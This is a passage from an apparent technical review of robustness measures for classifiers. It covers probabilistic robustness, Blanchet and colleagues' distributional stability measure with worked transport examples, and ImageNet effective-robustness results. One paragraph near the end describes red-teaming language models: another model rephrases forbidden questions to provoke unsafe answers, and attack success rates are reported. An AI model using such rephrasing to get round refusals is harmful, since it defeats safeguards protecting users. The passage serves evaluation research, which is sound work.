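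A tester could still use the method to express uncertainty. Based on the table, ResNet18's error rate on signs or objects it normally recognises would be about 3% under uniform noise and 24% under learned noise. If a scenario involves sensor noise of unknown shape, the tester could calculate the weighted sum once with each figure to get a range for the total risk. Measurements from the actual camera would narrow that range far more than a better search could.

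### Modelling the perturbations expected in use

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue for starting with such measurements. They say that adversarial robustness is not necessarily a valid measure of how robust even a single prediction is to naturally occurring changes, which they call real-world perturbations. A general measure therefore can't replace a model of the perturbations expected where the classifier will be used.

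For example, suppose a classifier uses temperature and humidity to decide whether a road is icy. One of its predictions would change if the temperature reading rose by 0.5 degrees, and another if the humidity reading rose by 3 percentage points. If the sensors' errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees for temperature and 3 percentage points for humidity, the first prediction changes about 3 times in 10 million readings and the second about once in six. Distance alone would rank the first as more fragile, because 0.5 is less than 3. Measuring both distances in standard deviations would give the right order, but the tester would first have to find out how large each sensor's errors are.

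The search for conservative noise has the same problem, because its pixel budget excludes many natural corruptions. Wang and colleagues also tested 21 trained networks on mild versions of common corruptions. For 16 of the networks, the weakest level of motion blur caused more errors than the learned noise at 16/255. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 kept 53.20% of its correct answers under the learned noise and only 33.78% under motion blur. Blur changes pixels along edges by much more than 16/255, so the search could not find it. For adversarially trained networks, the learned noise was at least a better warning than uniform noise. ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 scored 99.84% under uniform noise, 95.59% under learned noise and 89.34% under motion blur.

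Researchers have begun to replace generic noise with perturbations specific to a field. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tests common networks on MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical images, with corruptions chosen for such images. It concludes that probabilistic robustness is more practical than worst-case robustness for judging models under realistic perturbations. That is reasonable for scanner noise if the simulated corruptions resemble those of the scanners in use.

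Even a perfect model of the noise would not cover changes in the underlying data, because probabilistic robustness is measured around each test picture and takes the test pictures as given. A sign classifier could score 0.9999 on every picture from one country and misread most signs in another, since no noise pattern within the budget turns a domestic sign into a foreign one. If labelled pictures from both countries are available, a tester can measure probabilistic robustness in each and combine the results with scenario weights. Without such pictures, the tester would have to search over data distributions instead of the noise around individual pictures.

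Some changes are both noise and new data, such as fog in a valley that is foggy every morning. Scher and Trügler also think that real-world perturbations cannot be completely separated from distribution shift or from the general problem of performing well on new data.

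## The smallest shift that causes a set loss (Blanchet et al., 2024)

In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) start with a level of loss that the user would find unacceptable, such as an error rate of 30%, and find the smallest change in the data that would cause it. The larger this change, the more stable the model. Unlike expected damage and probabilistic robustness, this measure doesn't require the tester to describe beforehand how the inputs will change, so it needs no list of scenarios or estimate of how often fog or attacks occur. It does require a way to measure the size of a change in the data.

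Analysts in finance and insurance ask similar questions. *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) starts with a model of possible outcomes, sets a stress such as a higher average loss, and finds the closest distribution that produces it. In statistics and machine learning, *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) measure the smallest harmful change in the proportions of the data. These measures allow the share of rainy pictures to rise but don't allow the pictures themselves to change. Blanchet and colleagues used optimal transport to include altered pictures as well.

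### Moving probability at a cost

Optimal transport measures the difference between two distributions by the cheapest way of turning one into the other. In an invented example, half the pictures in one set have brightness 2 and half have brightness 5. In a second set, half have brightness 3 and half have 5. Moving a picture costs the square of the change in its brightness. The cheapest plan moves the pictures from 2 to 3 and leaves the others alone, so half the probability moves at a cost of 1, and the total is 0.5. Moving the pictures at 2 to 5 and those at 5 to 3 would produce the same second set, but at a cost of 6.5. The transport cost between two distributions P and Q is the cost of the cheapest plan:

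$$T(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat z,z)\sim\pi}\big[d(z,\hat z)\big]$$

The plan π gives the amount of probability moved from each old point ẑ to each new point z, and *d* is the transport cost per unit of probability moved between them. The probability moved out of the old points must match P, and the probability moved into the new points must match Q.

This suits altered inputs better than changed proportions. If the share of foggy pictures rises from 10% to 20%, no individual picture has changed, but the plan would have to turn clear pictures into foggy ones, and every changed pixel would add to the measured size of the shift. Blanchet and colleagues therefore give each data point a weight *w*, which starts at 1, and let the plan change the weight as well as the point. The weights must keep an average of 1, so when some points gain weight, others lose it.

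### One price for altering, another for reweighting

The cost of a change to one data point has two parts:

$$c=\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,\phi(w)$$

The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for altering inputs, and *d* is the squared distance between the old and new input. Changing a label carries an infinite penalty, so labels stay fixed. The parameter θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting. In the main version, φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1, and its average over the data is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another. A second version uses φ(w) = (w − 1)².

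The stability of a model *f* at a loss threshold *r* is then

$$\mathfrak{R}(f,r)=\min_{Q}\ M_c(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[W\,\ell(f,Z)\big]\ge r$$

P̂ is the test data with every weight equal to 1. Q is a changed version of that data, with points Z and weights W. M_c is the lowest cost of any transport plan between the two. The condition requires the weighted average loss to reach *r*.

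If θ₁ is infinite, no input may change, and the measure reduces to the earlier ones based on reweighting. If θ₂ is infinite instead, only the inputs may change. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, at 5 in their experiments, so raising one parameter lowers the other.

### An example with four data points

Suppose a test set contains four equally weighted points. The model already misclassifies one of them. The other three are at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 from the nearest input that the model would misclassify. The tester wants to know how much the test distribution must shift for the error rate to rise from 25% to 50%.

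One option is to move the nearest correct point until the model gets it wrong. This moves a quarter of the probability over a squared distance of 1, so it costs 0.25 θ₁. Another is to leave all the points in place and double the weight of the wrong one, which lowers the other three weights to 2/3. The cost is

$$\theta_2\left[\tfrac14\cdot 2\ln 2+\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23\right]\approx 0.144\,\theta_2$$

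The plan with the smallest shift may combine the two. Each data point has a quarter of the probability, and a plan can move just part of that.

| θ₁ | θ₂ | Moving only | Reweighting only | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.144 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

In the second row, the smallest shift raises the wrong point's share from 25% to about 35%, then moves about two thirds of the nearest correct point. Combining the two changes gives a smaller total shift because the first small changes in weight add almost nothing to it. In the third row, altering inputs adds so much to the total that the smallest shift uses only reweighting.

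### The dual problem

A computer can't search all possible distributions one by one. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, as long as *r* is below the largest possible loss and some technical conditions hold, the problem has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers. This form is called the dual:

$$\mathfrak{R}(f,r)=\max_{h\ge0,\ \alpha}\Big\{hr+\alpha+\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\Big[\min_{z,\,w}\big(c-h\,w\,\ell(f,z)-\alpha w\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

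One can think of *h* as a reward per unit of loss and *c* as a penalty for changing the data. The solution sets *h* just high enough for the average loss to reach *r*. The other number, α, keeps the average weight at 1. The paper's main text prints +αw inside the bracket, which would require the weights to average −1, but the proof has the correct minus sign.

Under the KL cost, α drops out and only *h* remains:

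$$\mathfrak{R}(f,r)=\max_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\big[e^{\,g_h(\hat z)/\theta_2}\big]\Big\}\qquad g_h(\hat z)=\max_z\big\{h\,\ell(f,z)-\theta_1 d(z,\hat z)\big\}$$

Here g_h is the largest value that altering one point can give to h times the loss minus θ₁ times the squared distance moved. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, g_h is the larger of h − θ₁d\* and 0, where d\* is the squared distance to the nearest point the model gets wrong. Moving a correctly classified point therefore increases this value only if h is greater than θ₁d\*.

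The solution also gives the most damaging distribution. Each point moves to the input with the largest profit, and its new weight is proportional to exp(g_h/θ₂), so points with larger profits get more weight. In the second row of the table, the solution is h = 0.3. The wrong point has a profit of 0.3 without moving, so its weight is e^0.5, or 1.65, compared with 1 for the others. Rescaling changes these weights to 1.42 and 0.86. For the nearest correct point, the cost of moving equals the gain, so the plan moves only as much of its weight as the threshold requires. The other two points stay in place because moving them would cost 1.2 and 2.7, which is more than the gain.

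A developer can use this distribution to see how much of the increase in loss comes from altering the data points and how much from reweighting them. Blanchet and colleagues first calculate the loss on the altered points at their original weights, then apply the new weights and attribute the rest of the increase to reweighting. The split depends on this order. In the example, alterations account for 17 of the 25 percentage points if they come first, but only 14.5 if reweighting comes first.

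### The limits of reweighting

If the model classifies all four points correctly, reweighting them cannot raise its error rate to the threshold, because every weight multiplies a loss of zero. A sign classifier that correctly classifies every picture in a domestic test set would therefore seem perfectly stable, even if it misclassifies most foreign signs. Namkoong and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence becomes infinite when new data fall outside the range of the old. They think this rarely matters in practice, since they mainly analyse real-valued performance measures. That argument is more convincing for a continuous loss than for one that is only 0 or 1.

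Even when the model makes some errors, reweighting reveals little under a 0-or-1 loss. The cheapest plan increases the weights of all the wrong points by the same factor. If the current error rate is *e*, the cost is

$$\theta_2\left[r\ln\frac{r}{e}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-e}\right]$$

For a fixed penalty and threshold, this value depends only on the error rate, so ranking models by it gives the same order as ranking by accuracy. The "group" that gains weight is the set of errors, whether or not they share a feature such as hospital or country. Gupta and Rothenhäusler define versions of the s-value for single variables, in which only the distribution of the chosen variable shifts and the rest of the data keep the same relation to it. A tester who knows that patients' ages will change could use the version for age.

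The result can also depend on very few points. In one demonstration, Blanchet and colleagues drew 200 points from two clouds and fitted a simple classifier with a 1% error rate. To raise the error to 30% by reweighting alone, the two misclassified points would have to carry 30% of the total weight. If the sample had happened to contain four misclassified points, the required shift would have been about a quarter smaller. This fits their finding on real data that estimates varied more from sample to sample as θ₁ rose and reweighting became the main kind of change. When both kinds of change were allowed and penalized equally, the most damaging distribution altered points moderately and didn't concentrate on a few of them.

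### Income, health insurance and COVID-19

Blanchet and colleagues tested the measure on three prediction tasks with tabular data. The first was to predict whether a Californian earned more than $50,000 a year, based on 76 features from a census survey. They trained three neural networks with 16 hidden units each on data from 2,000 people and evaluated them on another 2,000. One network had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had tilted training, which gives more influence to examples with a high loss.

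Blanchet et al. set the threshold at an average cross-entropy loss of 3.0. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Adversarial training and tilted training both produced a more stable network than ordinary training did. Adversarial training was better when altering inputs added little to the measured size of the shift, and tilted training was better when reweighting added little. The results for health insurance and COVID-19 were similar. The paper charts the scores but doesn't list their values.

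These results confirm that the measure responds to the two kinds of change as intended, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts performance on new data. Tilted training minimises

$$t\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,\ell/t}\big]$$

which, apart from a constant factor, is the same expression that the dual uses for reweighting. Adversarial training minimises the average of a quantity with the same form as the saboteur's profit. Each method thus trains a network on something close to the part of the measure where it later does well. All the income data also came from California, although the survey covers every American state. Checking whether the more stable networks lost less accuracy in other states would have been a stronger test.

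The threshold, an average cross-entropy of 3.0, is also extreme. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 50% scores only 0.69, and a model would score 3.0 if it gave the right answer a probability of 5% every time. The comparison therefore measures how much the data must change before a network becomes much worse than a coin toss, which may not be the failure a user wants to prevent.

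A second set of experiments looked for sensitive features. The distance allowed only one feature to change at a time, with an infinite price on changing any other. Blanchet and colleagues used a 0-or-1 loss, an error threshold of 40%, and prices of θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25. They compared a neural network with logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features. Blanchet and colleagues report these accuracies and most sensitive features:

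| Task | Data | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| income above $50,000 | 2,000 people to train on, 2,000 to evaluate | 83%; farm worker | 82%; American Indian |
| public health insurance | 2,000 and 2,000, all under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 67%; armed forces | 71%; citizenship status "abroad" |
| death from COVID-19 | 6,882 Brazilian patients, half for each purpose | 70%; aged 70 or over | 69%; weakened immune system |

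The feature "American Indian" was also the second most sensitive for logistic regression on income and the third for both models on health insurance. Blanchet and colleagues took this as a warning of possible discrimination and checked accuracy by racial group. On income, the neural network's accuracy was 72% for its worst group, compared with 82% overall. They then tried adversarial training that altered only the "American Indian" feature. In a test on another 5,000 people, this raised the worst group's accuracy considerably more than adversarial training on all racial features did.

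The sensitive features of the COVID-19 model revealed a different problem. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and over 70, but its macro F1 score, which weights deaths and survivals equally, was low in both groups because the model often missed the rarer outcome. It tended to predict survival for the younger patients and death for the older ones, largely regardless of their symptoms. Training a separate model for each age group substantially improved the score for both.

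The feature scores are therefore useful as a prompt for further checks, but comparisons between models require care. On health insurance, Blanchet and colleagues found the neural network less sensitive than logistic regression. The network was also more accurate, so its error rate had to rise by 11 percentage points to reach 40%, compared with only 7 for logistic regression. By reweighting alone, reaching 40% would take a shift of about 0.007 for the network and about 0.003 for logistic regression. Part of the difference in sensitivity may therefore come from the models' different initial error rates. Setting the threshold at a fixed increase over each model's own error rate would reduce this effect.

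In logistic regression, the distance a feature must move to change a prediction is inversely proportional to the size of its coefficient. If features can take any value, ranking them by this distance gives the same order as ranking them by coefficient size, which is much easier. Most categories in the data are coded as 0 or 1, and changing one at a time can create impossible records, such as a person who is 30% a farm worker and also a full-time cook. The measure is more useful for the neural network, which has no single coefficient for each feature.

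### How far the measure unifies the tests

Blanchet and colleagues group sensor errors and attacks together as data corruptions. Their measure represents both by the smallest changes that cause harm, even though sensor noise is not aimed at the model. It also counts fog, which is common, as a larger change than an attack. If fog changes every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance is about 123. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared distance of only 3, about 40 times smaller. Schwerdtner and colleagues objected that the average distance to an error ignores how likely each change is, and the same objection applies here.

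The measure covers distribution shifts only partly. A new hospital may use different staining, which the measure would have to treat as changes to pixels. It can't represent a change in the relation between inputs and labels, because it keeps labels fixed. In the income task, inflation alone could lift a person with the same job and hours above $50,000, and no finite θ₁ or θ₂ allows for that.

There is also no natural way to set the two penalties relative to each other. Rescaling a feature from metres to centimetres multiplies its squared distances by 10,000, although only the units have changed. Trying several pairs of penalties, as Blanchet and colleagues did, shows whether a ranking depends on the choice. To calibrate the penalties, a tester could calculate the total penalty for shifts that have already occurred, for example between two years of data. A future shift whose total penalty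 is less than a model's stability can't raise the loss to the threshold, provided that the labels still follow the same rule and the calculation is exact.

For deep networks, the computed shift is usually not exact. With some simple classifiers, standard software can solve the whole problem, and if the distances to the nearest errors are known, only the search for *h* remains. In a deep network, the program looks for harmful inputs by gradient ascent, much as an attack does. If it misses the alteration with the best trade-off between harm and size, it overestimates the shift needed to reach the set loss, and the model looks more stable than it is.

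### Later extensions and criticism

In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study the forward version of the question, which is how high the loss can rise within a fixed transport budget. They confirm that exact distances to an error can be hard to compute for nonlinear classifiers. Their method searches for nearby errors, narrows down the distance by repeated halving, and then sets how much probability to move to each. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it lowered accuracy more than existing attacks did in most settings.

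They also prove that cross-entropy can rank models in the wrong order. In the extreme case, a model that gets almost everything wrong within the budget can have a lower cross-entropy risk than a model that makes no errors. They found such reversals between trained CIFAR-10 networks, though their theorem covers much more extreme ones. As an invented example, take a threshold of 3.0. A model that is wrong on every picture but always gives the right answer a probability of 49% has a loss of only 0.71, while a model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million whenever it errs reaches 3.0 with an error rate of about 22%. A 0-or-1 loss avoids this problem but makes reweighting almost uninformative. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) offers a related fragility index for pairs of classes, with one version based on KL divergence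 and one on transport distance.

Errors from one change in the data can be easier to notice than errors from another, even when both changes cause the same number. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared ImageNet-C corruptions with unseen subtypes of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. It set the severity of each corruption so that a ResNet-50 network lost as much accuracy as it did on the new subtypes. The network's confidence fell by 17.3 points on average under corruption, but by only 9.9 under the new subtypes. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person would probably catch more of the errors from corruption, but a loss that counts only errors doesn't reflect this difference.

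*Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Liu, Li et al.) applies the method to language models. It tested eight open models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 ordinary questions, and six of them on 330 forbidden questions that a model should refuse. Another language model rephrased each question to provoke a failure, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The ranking of the models changed with the cost parameters and the error threshold. Attacks succeeded less often on Vicuna-13B (84.2%) than on ChatGLM2-6B (86.4%), but Vicuna was less stable at error thresholds between 10% and 20%. The search covered only a limited set of rephrasings, so it could have missed lower-cost ones that cause failures. The printed cost formula also has a mistake. It multiplies a cost parameter by the similarity of two questions, so an unrelated question would have a lower cost than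 a close paraphrase.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, make a similar distinction between a changed population and faulty data, but they work with shifts that have already happened. Once a model is in use, correct labels often arrive late or never, so an operator can see that the data have changed without knowing how much harm this does. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older, labelled data to estimate how well the model performs now and how much accuracy repairing the data would restore. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. The method needs no exchange rate between altering and reweighting, because the observed data determine the size of each. However, it requires data from the new conditions, so a car maker could use it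 only after collecting some pictures abroad, whereas it could estimate the smallest harmful shift from domestic pictures alone.

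## Whether one robustness test predicts another (the ImageNet testbed, 2020)

If models that did well on one robustness test also did well on all the others, a single test would be enough, and the weights in a composite score would hardly matter. If the results are unrelated, two models can have the same composite score even though one fails under adversarial attack and the other fails on data from a new country.

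*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions. It lists 78 models with ordinary training, 86 that use some method to make them more robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set. These groups add up to 194 models, 10 fewer than the stated total.

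They call a shift natural if the test pictures are unaltered, and synthetic if someone has altered existing pictures to test robustness. There are seven natural shifts:

- four new datasets: ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original ImageNet test set; ObjectNet, with objects in a variety of scenes; and single frames from two video collections
- two tests of neighbouring video frames, in which a model fails if it misclassifies any of up to 20 frames that look much like the first
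- ImageNet-A, a set of web pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Most of the 213 conditions are synthetic shifts. They include 20 types of corruption, most at five severities and in two file versions, as well as pictures repainted in another style and four projected gradient descent attacks. The attack budgets are small, at most 2/255 under ℓ∞.

### Distance from the line

Accuracy under a shift depends partly on how good the model is in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

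To separate the two effects, they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted pictures against its ordinary accuracy. The models with ordinary training lie close to a line. Ordinary accuracy explains practically all the variation on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on one set of video frames, and 83% on the other. The line is straight on a logit scale:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

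Here x is ordinary accuracy and β(x) is the accuracy the line predicts under the shift. Taori and colleagues fitted a and b using only the models with ordinary training. The logit scale stretches differences near 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is a larger change than one from 50% to 51%.

Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below this line, in percentage points:

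$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The most accurate model in the testbed was EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, a Google network trained with 300 million additional images. Its ImageNet accuracy was 88.3%. The line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points, only about an eighth of the predicted drop.

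A model can also have high effective robustness but low accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on out-of-focus pictures had an effective robustness of 1.3, higher than the Google network's, but an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy under the shift with a robustness intervention minus the accuracy under the shift without it. They consider an intervention useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

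Effective robustness shows whether a robustness test provides information beyond ordinary accuracy. It isn't a loss, so it doesn't belong in a weighted sum of expected damage. A manufacturer selling only in the new conditions should choose the model with 76% accuracy there over the one with 75%, even though the second model's accuracy drops less when conditions change.

### Few gains carried over

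The testbed contains many versions of ResNet-50, which makes the effect of training easier to see. The first three columns of figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last is in percentage points.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Average under corruptions | Average under attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21.2 | −0.77 |
| simulated fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 | −0.83 |
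| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 0.21 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (varied distortions) | 75.8 | 58.3 | 33.7 | −0.08 |
| adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 62.4 | 32.4 | about 60 | 0.53 |
| very large web dataset | 81.2 | 54.0 | 21.4 | 1.35 |

The varied distortions raised accuracy under corruptions by almost 17 points but left the network close to the line on ImageNetV2. Several other ResNet-50s in the testbed had ordinary training, and their effective robustness ranges from −0.77 to 0.31, so differences of a point or less may come from training details unrelated to robustness. Of the networks in the table, only the one trained with the large web dataset is well outside that range, and it did no better than the ordinary network under attack.

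Taori and colleagues calculated the correlation between effective robustness on the synthetic shifts and effective robustness on the natural ones, using all the models that were not trained in the ordinary way.

| Natural shift | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| single frames, ImageNet video | 0.60 | 0.30 |
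| single frames, YouTube | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| neighbouring frames, ImageNet video | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| neighbouring frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that results under corruptions account for about 6% of the variation in results on ImageNetV2. The high correlations between results under attacks and on neighbouring frames are plausible, because both tests use the worst result among many similar images.

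Averaging over corruptions also hides correlations of opposite sign. Effective robustness on neighbouring frames from ImageNet videos has a correlation of 0.80 with robustness to JPEG compression, but about −0.6 with robustness to simulated fog.

Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help consistently. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures as the Google network scored −0.23. The amount of data did not seem to matter on its own. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, or on fewer classes, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

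### Correlation, transfer and logical implication

A claim that one kind of robustness "leads to" another can mean three different things.

Two robustness tests are correlated across models when models that do well in one tend to do well in the other. The correlation depends on which models are compared and on whether the analyst corrects for ordinary accuracy. An earlier study of YouTube videos found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They attribute the difference to their correction for accuracy and to more careful selection of the video frames. Ordinary accuracy may also explain part of the 0.759 correlation that Agnihotri and colleagues found between results in artificial and real bad weather, since a better model tends to score higher in both.

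Transfer from training occurs when training a model for one test improves its results on another. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered colour saturation. This cut its accuracy loss under such changes from 12 points to 1, but its loss across video frames only from 19 to 18. Of all the synthetic tests, brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, at 0.56. Yet training on brightness changes raised effective robustness only from −0.36 to −0.28 and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost a point.

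Logical implication means that one result guarantees another. If a model provably withstands every change of up to 8/255 to a picture, we know without an experiment that it also withstands all random noise within that limit. But the proof doesn't cover fog or a foreign sign, and surviving AutoAttack doesn't prove that a model withstands every change within the limit.

A buyer can use a correlation between two tests to shorten a list of models, provided that those models resemble the ones in the study. A developer choosing a training method needs evidence that gains on one test carry over to the other. Anyone who wants to leave out a test as redundant needs evidence that passing the other test implies passing it.

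Even the linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift is only a correlation, and a single line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet perform close to random guessing on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues attribute this bend to how the images were selected, since each was chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified it.

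Later studies found other exceptions, often involving a spurious correlation, which is a cue that goes with the right label in the training data but not everywhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the line then becomes a moon-shaped curve. A method that estimates accuracy without labels, from how often pairs of models agree, is also too optimistic in this case because the agreement figures lie above the accuracies. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can reverse. In an experiment with coloured digits, models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse after the shift if many training labels were wrong and the models had learned those wrong labels. Stopping training early kept the relationship positive.

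A test may not even predict results for a stronger version of the same shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the shift is only slightly stronger, including among large pretrained models.

### When adversarial training helps with other changes

The 2021 RobustBench paper seems more encouraging about transfer between robustness tests. Croce and colleagues took CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand adversarial attacks and tested them on corrupted images, a newly collected test set and images from another source. Models with higher accuracy under attack were also more accurate on all three.

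However, they compared plain accuracies, and they note that accuracy under attack often rose with ordinary accuracy, so the better models may simply have been better classifiers. Adversarially trained models did tend to be considerably more accurate on corrupted pictures than ordinarily trained ones, especially when trained with an ℓ2 budget. PRBench's results for random noise are consistent with this.

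The ImageNet figures appear to contradict this because adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50's average accuracy under corruptions fell from 41.6% to 32.4%, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 62.4%. ShuffleNet, a small network with ordinary training and a similar ordinary accuracy of 60.6%, reached only 23.6% under corruptions. Adversarial training thus made ResNet-50 more robust than its reduced accuracy would predict, but less accurate under corruptions than ordinary training did.

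On video, too, adversarially trained models made steadier predictions across neighbouring frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points for ImageNet videos and 4.9 for YouTube videos. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, adversarial training helped. One adversarially trained network with extra layers to suppress noise had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without the adversarial training or the extra layers. Training on corruptions also helped in some cases. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points on single YouTube frames, but did not gain on the other datasets.

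Adversarial training can make a model worse in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Croce and colleagues found that models trained with an ℓ∞ budget were worse than ordinary models at giving low confidence to images unlike anything in their training data, which matters if a system passes uncertain cases to a person. Models trained with an ℓ2 budget did about as well as ordinary models.

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out when training on adversarially perturbed data makes a spurious correlation more or less harmful. In a common example of such a correlation, most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs appear in front of water. A classifier can learn the background instead of the bird and then fail on waterbirds on land.

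Their model has two features, one for the bird and one for the background. They fit a linear classifier with weights w, then shift every training point z with label y (+1 or −1) in the direction that most weakens the right answer:

$$z'=z-\varepsilon\,y\,\Delta\qquad\text{with}\qquad \Delta_\infty=\operatorname{sign}(w)\quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_2=\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}$$

They fit a second classifier to the shifted points and compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data where each kind of bird appears equally often against both backgrounds.

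An ℓ∞ attack shifts both features by the same amount, so it weakens the feature that separates the classes less by a larger proportion. Suppose the bird feature is centred at +2 and −2 for the two classes, the background feature is centred at +1 and −1, and the two features nearly always match in training. In this invented example, an attack of size 0.5 cuts the bird feature's distance from zero by a quarter, to 1.5, and the background feature's by half, to 0.5. The second classifier therefore relies more on the bird feature. If the background had separated the classes more clearly, the attack would have increased the reliance on the background instead.

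| Training data | ℓ∞ perturbations | ℓ2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| strong spurious correlation, background easier to classify | can harm | can harm |
| strong spurious correlation, bird easier to classify | can help | no consistent gain |
| moderate spurious correlation | help in a broad range of cases | no consistent gain |

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues described the relationship as a trade-off, in which ℓ2 training increases the reliance on spurious features and ℓ∞ training does so if those features have a larger scale. Wang and colleagues later added conditions under which the trade-off disappears. They confirmed their calculations with ordinary adversarial training, which computes new attacks at every step, but only for linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. It is hard to measure how easily a classifier can separate each feature in real photographs. Developers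 therefore can't yet use the conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help, and have to test the model on pictures with changed backgrounds.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the 2020 models learned from ImageNet alone. Developers now often start from a network pretrained on web data, such as CLIP, and may then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives accuracies for one version of CLIP, in per cent:

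| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.35 | 61.90 | 48.30 | 77.60 | 0.00 |
| ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | 81.30 | 70.60 | 45.10 | 65.60 | 0.00 |
| WISE-FT (averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks) | 82.50 | 73.10 | 51.60 | 75.10 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy by 13 points and accuracy on ImageNetV2 by almost 9, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 12. Ordinary accuracy would therefore have correctly ranked the original and fine-tuned models on new photographs, but not on sketches and paintings. WISE-FT recovered most of the loss on ImageNet-R. Under adversarial attack, all three models were wrong on practically every picture. Extensive pretraining can therefore protect a model against some distribution shifts without protecting it against attacks,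 as was also the case for the ResNet-50 trained on web pictures in 2020.

Success on one kind of shift doesn't guarantee success on others for these models either. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) combined several shifts in the same test. Large pretrained models did well on datasets with controlled shifts but often did worse on real-world data, which can contain several unlabelled shifts. Spurious correlation was much harder for models than the other shifts, even when those occurred together. The review *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) found that researchers still evaluate defences against a limited range of attacks, and recommended testing for distribution shifts, noise and adversarial perturbations.

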